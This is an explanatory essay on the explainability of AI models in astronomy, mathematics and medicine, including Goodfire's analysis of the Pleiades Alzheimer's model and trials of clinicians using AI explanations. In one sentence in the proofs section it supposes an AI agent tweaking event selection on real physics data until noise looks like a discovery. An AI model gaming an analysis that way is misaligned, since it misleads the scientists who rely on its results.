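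Astronomers who photograph black holes have much less data to check a model against. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world, but they record so little of the incoming signal that very different images can fit the data. Its scientists make images by several methods and trust the features that keep appearing. For the black hole at the center of our galaxy, most of the images showed a ring. The positions of the bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so the scientists did not treat the spots as real.

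Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers should trust an opaque network only where other methods provide independent checks, and that they then have little need to explain it. This view is close to reliabilism. In one of their examples, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive, and a network trained on those trails found 2,487 more possible ones. Experts who looked at these confirmed 1,701 and rejected the other 786 without needing to know how the network worked.

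They are more worried about simulations of the hot gas around our galaxy's black hole, which use known equations and no machine learning. The Event Horizon Telescope team tested many of these simulations against eleven observed properties. Six matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer. The team can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the computation is too crude. So scientists can write down every equation in a model and still be unable to explain why it fails.

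Methods that learn from these simulations can inherit their faults. One such method, PRIMO, is not a neural network and is fairly easy to understand. It learned from simulations what black holes look like and produced an image of the one in the galaxy M87 that is twice as sharp as the original. The risk of inherited faults is smaller for M87's black hole because one clear group of simulations matches it. Doboszewski and Elder would have more reason to distrust the extra detail in an image of our own galaxy's black hole, even if the method were easy to understand.

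### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematicians can check a result in a way that physicists can't. They can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean will test whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots wrote the proof themselves, but with a proof checker they could also accept a proof from an AI system before anyone had understood it. Grosso and colleagues think proof checking has been crucial to recent progress in AI for mathematics, because a system can try wild ideas and the checker will catch the failures.

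The checker certifies only the statement it receives, so somebody has to read that statement carefully. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because there are no such primes. A mistake in a definition can make an impressive-looking theorem true for the same trivial reason. Mathematicians may also have no idea why a certified theorem is true or where else the method of proof would work, but they can safely use the theorem in the meantime.

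A physics analysis has no equivalent, because whether it is correct depends on how well the simulation resembles nature, which physicists may learn only in hindsight. This matters more as AI agents begin to write and run whole analyses. An agent that can see the real data may adjust its selection of events until a chance fluctuation looks like a particle. Grosso and colleagues therefore want agents to tune an analysis only on simulated events and apply it to the real data at the end. Physicists would still have to check the agent's code and reasoning, which can take as much work as writing the analysis themselves.

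## Looking inside an Alzheimer's blood test

The company Prima Mente wanted an explanation for much the same reason as particle physicists who hope a model will suggest new theory. Its model, Pleiades, could apparently detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in a blood sample, but the company didn't know which features of the DNA the model used. It turned to Goodfire, a company that sells tools and services for interpreting AI models. In January 2026 they published their finding that Pleiades relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments.

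### A diagnosis from fragments of DNA

Doctors have traditionally confirmed Alzheimer's with brain scans or spinal taps (LaMotte, 2026, *A new blood test may predict Alzheimer’s risk*). Blood tests for proteins are now an alternative. In August 2026, the FDA cleared one for people as young as 40 with possible symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). The test measures forms of amyloid and tau, proteins that build up in patients' brains, so doctors already know why its results should be related to the disease.

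Pleiades uses cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it can help identify whether a fragment came from the brain or the immune system.

Prima Mente first trained Pleiades on human DNA. The largest version has 7 billion parameters, and its training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one DNA letter or one methyl group. The model learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Prima Mente then used it for diagnosis. Pleiades turns each DNA fragment from a patient's blood into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A second network combines the embeddings within each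 selected region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction for the patient. Prima Mente trained this second network on 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Their blood supplied more than 30 billion fragments.

The 2025 preprint on the model, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, claims high accuracy for both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports an "89% success rate", rising to 97% with protein markers added, but gives no margin of error or number of patients. The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for Alzheimer's.

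Prima Mente had practical reasons for wanting more than a score. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company had thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and had to choose which to test in the laboratory on the way to FDA approval. It also hoped to find drug targets and ways to improve the model. It couldn't get an explanation by questioning Pleiades, because a diagnostic model works on biological data instead of words, a difficulty described in The New York Times' *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*.

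### Finding what the embeddings contain

Goodfire began with probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict a known property from another model's internal numbers. For example, researchers might take the embeddings of 10,000 fragments of known length, fit a simple formula that predicts length from the embedding, and test it on new fragments. If the formula works, the embeddings contain information about length.

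Goodfire's probes accurately recovered a fragment's length and methylation, but they recovered less about where in the genome it came from. These results don't show that the diagnosis depends on length or methylation, because an embedding may contain information that the second network doesn't use, just as the flood town's records might include the day of the week.

To find out what the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder. A single number in an embedding seldom has a clear meaning, because a network can represent a concept as a combination of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is another network, which researchers train to find such combinations, called features. It works in three steps:

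1. It calculates a strength for each of a large number of possible features.
2. It sets all but the strongest few to zero.
3. It tries to rebuild the original embedding from the features that remain.

If feature i has strength zᵢ and consists of the combination dᵢ, the rebuilt embedding is

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ·dᵢ,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the features to make x̂ as close as possible to the original x.

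Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (4, 3), and there are three possible features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6), with b equal to zero. The autoencoder could rebuild the embedding as 4A + 3B or as 5C. If it may use only one feature, it has to use C. Researchers then look at the fragments for which C is strongest. If those fragments are all short, the researchers might label C "short fragments". That label is their interpretation, and training doesn't guarantee that a feature will match a biological concept. The rebuilt embedding also usually doesn't match the original exactly, so the features can miss something that the diagnosis depends on.

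Goodfire used a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of features per fragment, so some fragments can have more than others. Goodfire trained it on the cell-free DNA from Pleiades's original training data. The features therefore described DNA in general, and Goodfire still had to connect them to Alzheimer's.

### Nine features and a surprise

Goodfire made that connection with gradient attribution, which estimates how much the final output depends on each feature. If raising a feature's strength from 5.0 to 5.1 raises the Alzheimer's score by 0.02, the score changes by 0.2 per unit of strength. Multiplying that rate by the feature's strength gives a common estimate of its contribution, 5 × 0.2 = 1. The estimate can be wrong if the score responds differently to larger changes, so it helps to check it by removing the feature and rerunning the model. Goodfire reports that it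 removed the main signals to look for weaker ones behind them.

Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Researchers already used fragment lengths to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had studied them systematically in Alzheimer's.

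There is a plausible biological reason for fragment length to matter. DNA in a cell winds around clusters of protein to form nucleosomes. About 147 DNA letters fit around each cluster, and a typical fragment in the blood has 167, including a short linking piece. How a cell dies and how tightly its DNA is wound affect where the DNA breaks, so a feature correlated with length could instead represent something else, such as the type of cell.

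Goodfire looked for signs that Pleiades represents these lengths differently from other lengths. When Goodfire reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and the curve's bend changed near biologically important lengths. Goodfire describes 167 letters as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so this detail is weak evidence.

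### Eleven measurements instead of seven billion parameters

Goodfire next tested whether it could identify patients from fragment lengths, without using Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidate measurements per person. The measures included the average length and the share of fragments too short to go around a nucleosome core. Goodfire replaced the raw values with rankings within each person, so a laboratory process that made all of someone's fragments slightly longer would have little effect.

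With 2,478 candidate measurements and only 81 people, many will look useful by luck. If none had a connection to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. To reduce this problem, Goodfire drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, allowing repeats, and kept a measurement only if the selection procedure chose it in at least 90 of the samples. Eleven measurements met that threshold, and Goodfire put them into a logistic regression, the kind of simple model that performed as well as the aftershock network. Repeated sampling helps remove measurements that depend on one or two unusual people, but not coincidences that run through the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people.

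Goodfire calls this step distillation, but it judged the regression by how well it identified patients, not by how closely it matched Pleiades's outputs. The regression therefore differs from the surrogate for the flood network. If it identifies patients well, that is evidence that fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's, even if Goodfire was wrong about what Pleiades relies on.

### What a test on 25 people can show

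The test group was 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. They differed from the Oxford group mainly in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and in any effects of collecting and sequencing the blood. Goodfire also built regressions from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, using the same selection procedure:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
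|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals matter more than the AUROC scores here. Suppose the test results of patients and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, half the people at a clinic have Alzheimer's, and doctors choose the cut-off with the fewest errors. An AUROC of 0.78 then means about 29 wrong results in every 100. An AUROC of 0.56 would mean about 46, hardly better than tossing a coin, and 0.95 would mean about 12. The data are compatible with anything in this range, but they give some evidence that fragment length is better than guessing, since the whole interval is above 0.5.

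An interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of people. To cut the margin for fragment length from about 0.2 to 0.05 on either side, Goodfire would need about 15 times as many people, or roughly 380.

Goodfire also says that fragment length generalizes better than the other kinds of measurement. Fragment length scored 0.23 higher than methylation, but if the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. The real interval may be narrower because Goodfire tested both models on the same people. A direct comparison would recalculate the difference in each random sample of the 25. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is far too small to mean much, and the same is true of the comparison with the 0.82 that Decoding Bio gives for Pleiades itself.

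On a separate Parkinson's disease dataset, Goodfire's final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire suggests this means the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. It may be, but a classifier that had picked up some quirk of the Alzheimer's studies would also fail on Parkinson's patients. To find out whether the classifier can tell the two diseases apart, researchers would have to test it on a group that includes patients with each disease, with all the blood samples handled the same way.

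Other researchers have been cautious even with much more data. WashU's *Blood test powered by AI could transform diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 15 blood proteins to distinguish four brain diseases. Its developers built the classifier using data from more than 3,200 people, then tested it on 225 others whose brains pathologists had examined after death. It was 92.3% accurate, but it is still not ready for clinical use.

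### Why better scores would not explain the disease

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that evidence about a model, however good, does not justify this kind of conclusion about the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose that Goodfire repeats the test on thousands of people, the AUROC is 0.95, and further work confirms that Pleiades relies on fragment length. By their argument, it still would not follow that Alzheimer's changes how DNA breaks.

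Reliability concerns the model's predictions, and faithfulness concerns the explanation of the model. Neither involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so the two together can't establish the phenomenon's causes or mechanism. Oh and Jin apply this to mechanistic interpretability too, arguing that a more detailed account of a network's internal computations gives researchers more information only about the network.

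They support the argument with three cases. In a real one from 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Post-hoc explanations correctly highlighted the marker that labels the left or right side of the image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped the networks tell them apart. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

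Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake, but it wouldn't expose a misleading pattern that holds everywhere. Suppose that staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the disease and a network that detects the position would make the same predictions at every hospital. A sick patient in the healthy position would distinguish the two networks, but the tests wouldn't include one. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, which requires some knowledge of X-rays and the disease.

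In their last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading pattern. Two computer programs can both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up a table. A faithful explanation of either program wouldn't show how a child multiplies. Oh and Jin also consider including known causes in the model from the start. A faithful explanation might then describe the real causes, but only because the researchers built them into the model.

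### Applying the argument to fragment length

The first two cases could apply to Pleiades. If the Oxford staff had let patients' blood stand longer than healthy people's, white blood cells might have burst and released extra DNA, and the model could have been detecting the delay. The OPTIMA result is some evidence against this, since a fault at one site would probably not recur at another. But if patients in both studies were taking a drug that affects how cells die, fragment length would identify them in both places without being part of the disease. Goodfire lists as a limitation that fragment length may reflect either the disease or an artifact of data collection.

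The last case matters less to a doctor. If a test were right about every patient, she could use it without knowing whether it relied on the mechanism of the disease. The mechanism would matter in Prima Mente's search for drugs, because a drug that changed fragment lengths might help a patient no more than banning sandbags would help the flooded town.

The argument also doesn't show that fragment length is a special case. Scientists can nearly always think of more than one mechanism that fits their observations, and they choose between them by experiment. Oh and Jin say that a claim about mechanism needs outside evidence of this kind, but they leave open whether it would be enough.

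Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), compares opaque models with human experts, much as Peters does. He argues that even an approximate explanation can contribute to scientific knowledge, as long as researchers state its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. He excludes explanation methods that do no better than random guessing, which include many popular ones, according to a study he cites.

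The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because both hold that an explanation of a model can't establish anything about the world without outside evidence. The later one has a stricter standard for hypotheses, counting an explanation of a model as one only if researchers can connect it to existing theory, compare it with other evidence, or test it. Goodfire's finding meets this standard because nucleosomes and the cancer research make it plausible, and anyone with suitable blood samples can test it.

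Oh's comparison with human experts supports it less. People trust an experienced doctor because she has been right many times, but sparse autoencoders don't yet have a comparable record of finding biomarkers that prove reliable.

### A hypothesis, a simpler model and a diagnosis

Goodfire's analysis already seems good enough for choosing the next experiment. Prima Mente had to choose from thousands of candidates, and a wrong choice would waste laboratory time without harming a patient. Researchers could start by taking several samples from the same person and processing them after different delays to see how much the fragment lengths change. They could also measure people before treatment starts.

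The regression is worth testing separately. Another laboratory could apply it to several hundred new people, with the 11 measurements and their weights fixed in advance. If it did as well as Pleiades, Prima Mente would have a readable model for this task, and Rudin would see no reason to use the opaque one.

No result of this kind appears to have been published by early October 2026. Goodfire says experiments are under way and a publication will follow. Confirmation from an independent group would be especially useful, because Goodfire's account is a customer story that advertises its services, and Prima Mente has its own interest in a successful test. A newer paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), mentions tasks with cell-free DNA in its abstract but not detecting Alzheimer's.

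Nobody should diagnose a patient from these results yet. A clinical study called SANDBOX may eventually provide better evidence. It will test a combination of blood markers, online memory tests and AI to help sort patients referred to UK memory clinics, according to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*. GEN describes Pleiades as already in use in the study at 15 sites, but at least one site was still preparing, with a start date of September 2026, according to NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX*. Patients there will have the tests on top of their standard care, so they can still get the usual assessment if a result is wrong.

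Doctors would still need to know what can distort the result. Richard Isaacson, an Alzheimer's prevention researcher quoted by LaMotte, never orders a test for the protein p-tau217 on its own, partly because a cold or kidney trouble can skew it. Knowing this helps him decide when to doubt a result, even without a complete account of Alzheimer's. Researchers don't yet know which illnesses, drugs and laboratory delays would skew a test based on fragment length.

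## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

At least once, reading an AI model exposed a dangerous fault before anyone used the model on patients. The evidence that explanations help doctors decide about individual patients is much weaker. Many people hope that explanations will show doctors when to doubt a model's output, much as knowing what can skew a blood test shows them when to doubt its result.

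### Asthma as a good sign

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

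Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A model trained on these records learns that asthma predicts a lower risk of death, but its inputs don't show that intensive care was the reason.

Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients died after intensive care, compared with 11% of all patients, and that 25% of the asthma patients would have died if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients is well calibrated, and a test on held-out records will confirm the figure because those patients had intensive care too. But if doctors respond to the low predicted risk by sending asthma patients home, they remove the treatment that kept the risk low, and the death rate rises to 25%.

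The researchers could have repaired this fault in the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma as an input. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight.

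Their worry was justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the original project. It has the form

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death, g is a fixed transformation and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a graph of how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a similar chart for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look through all 56 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned about chest pain too, but nobody knew because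 the rule-based method had missed it.

Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what people use the model for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under usual care. But it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The asthma rule strongly supports Rudin's argument for readable models. It is weaker support for giving every doctor a post-hoc explanation with every prediction. The researchers who noticed the rule had time to study the whole model, and they read its rules directly, not through a second model. They also knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the misleading input had been an obscure blood value, the rule might have looked reasonable.

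### Faults that outside testing exposed

A test on patient records, rather than explanations, exposed a well-known failure of a prediction model used in hospitals. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, sold a proprietary model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and his co-authors published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

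Knowing the inputs would have raised doubts about the model. The health news site STAT reported that one input was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion of sepsis. In 2022 Epic revised the model to depend less on such orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A 2024 study led by Fahad Kamran, also at Michigan, found that the Epic model's AUROC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. A hospital that installs a newer version should therefore check how well it predicts sepsis before doctors begin treatment.

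Outside tests also revealed the failure of the COVID-19 networks that relied on markers in chest X-rays, though post-hoc explanations helped to show why they had failed. In 2021 Michael Roberts and his co-authors examined 62 papers on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays or CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of small children, so a network could score well by distinguishing adults from children.

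Researchers have since developed more ways to look for shortcuts in medical images. *Mask of Truth* notes that these methods often search for one type of bias and need to know in advance what it is. Developers need to use these methods and also test at other hospitals. Testing doesn't require knowing the bias in advance, but it would probably have missed the asthma problem, because other hospitals also send such patients to intensive care.

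### Clinicians given biased advice

Some faults will get past the developers, and clinicians may be the last who can catch them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians do this. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), according to The Hospitalist.

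Some cases came with a prediction from a standard AI model, and others with one from a model that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to also see a heat map on the chest X-ray, marking the areas that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have alerted an attentive participant that something was wrong.

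| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to bias, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment rules out the idea that heat maps reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, though it doesn't prove they are useless. It used written cases instead of real patients and tested only one kind of explanation. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanations.

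### Explanations for doctors and for everyone else

A larger comparison of explanations appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI advice, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

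| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, the written reasons would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3), without helping anyone recognize a mistake. This calculation also weights a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, although patients would not consider them equally bad.

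Xu and colleagues gave the 153 primary care physicians in the study a harder task, asking them to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them most, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the written reasons helped them least. Wrong advice did not mislead them the way it misled the public. The lead author attributes this to doctors already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it.

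That may be true, but doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't get much less accurate. They also seem to have trusted the AI too little. Its predictions were right in about 79% of their cases, but they named the right disease only about 60% of the time, even with three guesses. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis, so the researchers suggest that people commit to a diagnosis first.

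### Trials in which explanations helped

Explanations have improved doctors' accuracy in some experiments, usually when they pointed to something the doctor could check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that locates the features dermatologists already look for in a mole. Its explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested 76 dermatologists and found that explanations improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. Experienced dermatologists gained no more or less than others.

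Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees look for bleeding in 50 brain scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. They lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. The marks made them less likely to ignore correct advice and helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

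*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which the AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with explanatory marks multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with reading the scan unaided. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to 88%. This figure combines the benefit of the prediction itself with any benefit of the marks.

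Marks on a scan are useful because they show the doctor where to look. If the AI marks a bright patch, she can see for herself whether it is blood. This kind of explanation might help her even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its prediction.

The form of a written explanation matters too. In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and co-authors (*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*), radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

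Other favorable results are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that would have misled them if the AI had been wrong.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but this count overstates the effect of explanations. It includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with explanations added, and the gain from adding explanations was too small to distinguish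 from chance. In the one study run live in an emergency department, none of the 45 physicians changed their diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that researchers had chosen for being wrong. Both studies that found protection used designs meant to make clinicians think harder, and one presented arguments for competing diagnoses. Most of the 51 studies were small (the median was 10 clinicians), so these totals are rough.

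### Why trust can rise without accuracy

An explanation can help a doctor catch errors only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Take a model that is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given prediction is right are 4 to 1. Let a be the chance that the explanation looks convincing when the prediction is right, and b the chance that it looks convincing when the prediction is wrong. After a convincing explanation, the odds become

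4 × a/b.

If a and b are both 0.9, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so the doctor has learned nothing about whether to follow the advice, even if she feels more confident. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. An unconvincing one lowers them to 4 × 0.1/0.7, or about 0.57 to 1, a probability of 36%. In that case she should look for another diagnosis.

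The setup of the skin experiment almost guaranteed that the written reasons would have a high b, because the language model was given the prediction and had to justify it. In one case, a benign mole was predicted to be melanoma, and the explanation described it as uneven in shape and color, as melanomas often are. Xu and colleagues found that such explanations rarely invented features and more often relied on ambiguous ones that a layperson could not judge. A heat map centered on the mole has a similar problem, since it looks right whether the answer is "melanoma" or "harmless".

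A useful explanation would have to reveal something that the doctor knows to be wrong or can check. It might show that a pneumonia prediction depends on the patient's age, that asthma is lowering a risk score, or that nothing in the training data resembles this patient. It also has to be faithful to the model, which is hard to guarantee for the models that most need explaining. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use statistics, describes a theoretical result on Shapley values in a blog post. Standard Shapley values are exact for a model that adds up the effects of its inputs, but people can already read such a model without them. When many inputs interact, as they do in a deep network, each score is an average over so many combinations that it may mean very little.

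Hullman also questions how researchers count errors of trust. If a doctor correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than she is, she should follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. When it is, her decision would count as over-reliance in most studies. It would be fairer to judge whether she followed the AI in the right kinds of cases, given what she could know at the time.

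Sometimes clinicians lack a clear definition of what the model predicts. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of it. Many left out urine output, one of the best predictors of poor outcomes. A doctor who reads "80% risk of kidney injury" needs to know which definition the developers used before she can decide what to do, and a heat map won't tell her. Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy and clear definitions are usually enough to justify treating current patients, and that research into causes mainly helps future ones. The asthma case is an exception, because an accurate model would have harmed patients as soon as doctors acted on it.

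### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

News reports often repeat that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. The figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news item on the study gives the number as 126, but the paper consistently gives 128.

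The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" directly before words like "test", "trial" or "interview". It would miss an abstract that mentions a "user study" or says that 76 dermatologists took part. Suh and colleagues mention an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had tested their methods with users. They argue that even if the search undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

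Their closer reading of the 128 papers is probably more informative than the percentage. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In some, researchers only asked participants whether the system was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously bad one. A developer can't learn from such tests whether a doctor would notice a mistake.

### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

US and European law both give a lot of weight to a person's ability to review an AI system's advice. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need FDA clearance. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The tools in these experiments that read X-rays,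 moles and brain scans therefore don't qualify, but a model that uses hospital records might.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA suggests that makers describe the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language. A doctor must also have time to review this information, which is why the FDA has treated alerts for emergencies such as sepsis as devices.

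A software maker can meet the independent-review condition without showing that doctors who review the basis for its recommendations catch errors. Jabbour's participants could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased predictions, and they still did much worse than without AI. The exemption may also remove independent testing, the check that worked best for sepsis, because exempt software doesn't have to be tested that way before hospitals use it.

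The EU's AI Act relies on human review in a different way, by adding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that state their accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the design must let people oversee the system effectively and override it, and those people should remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

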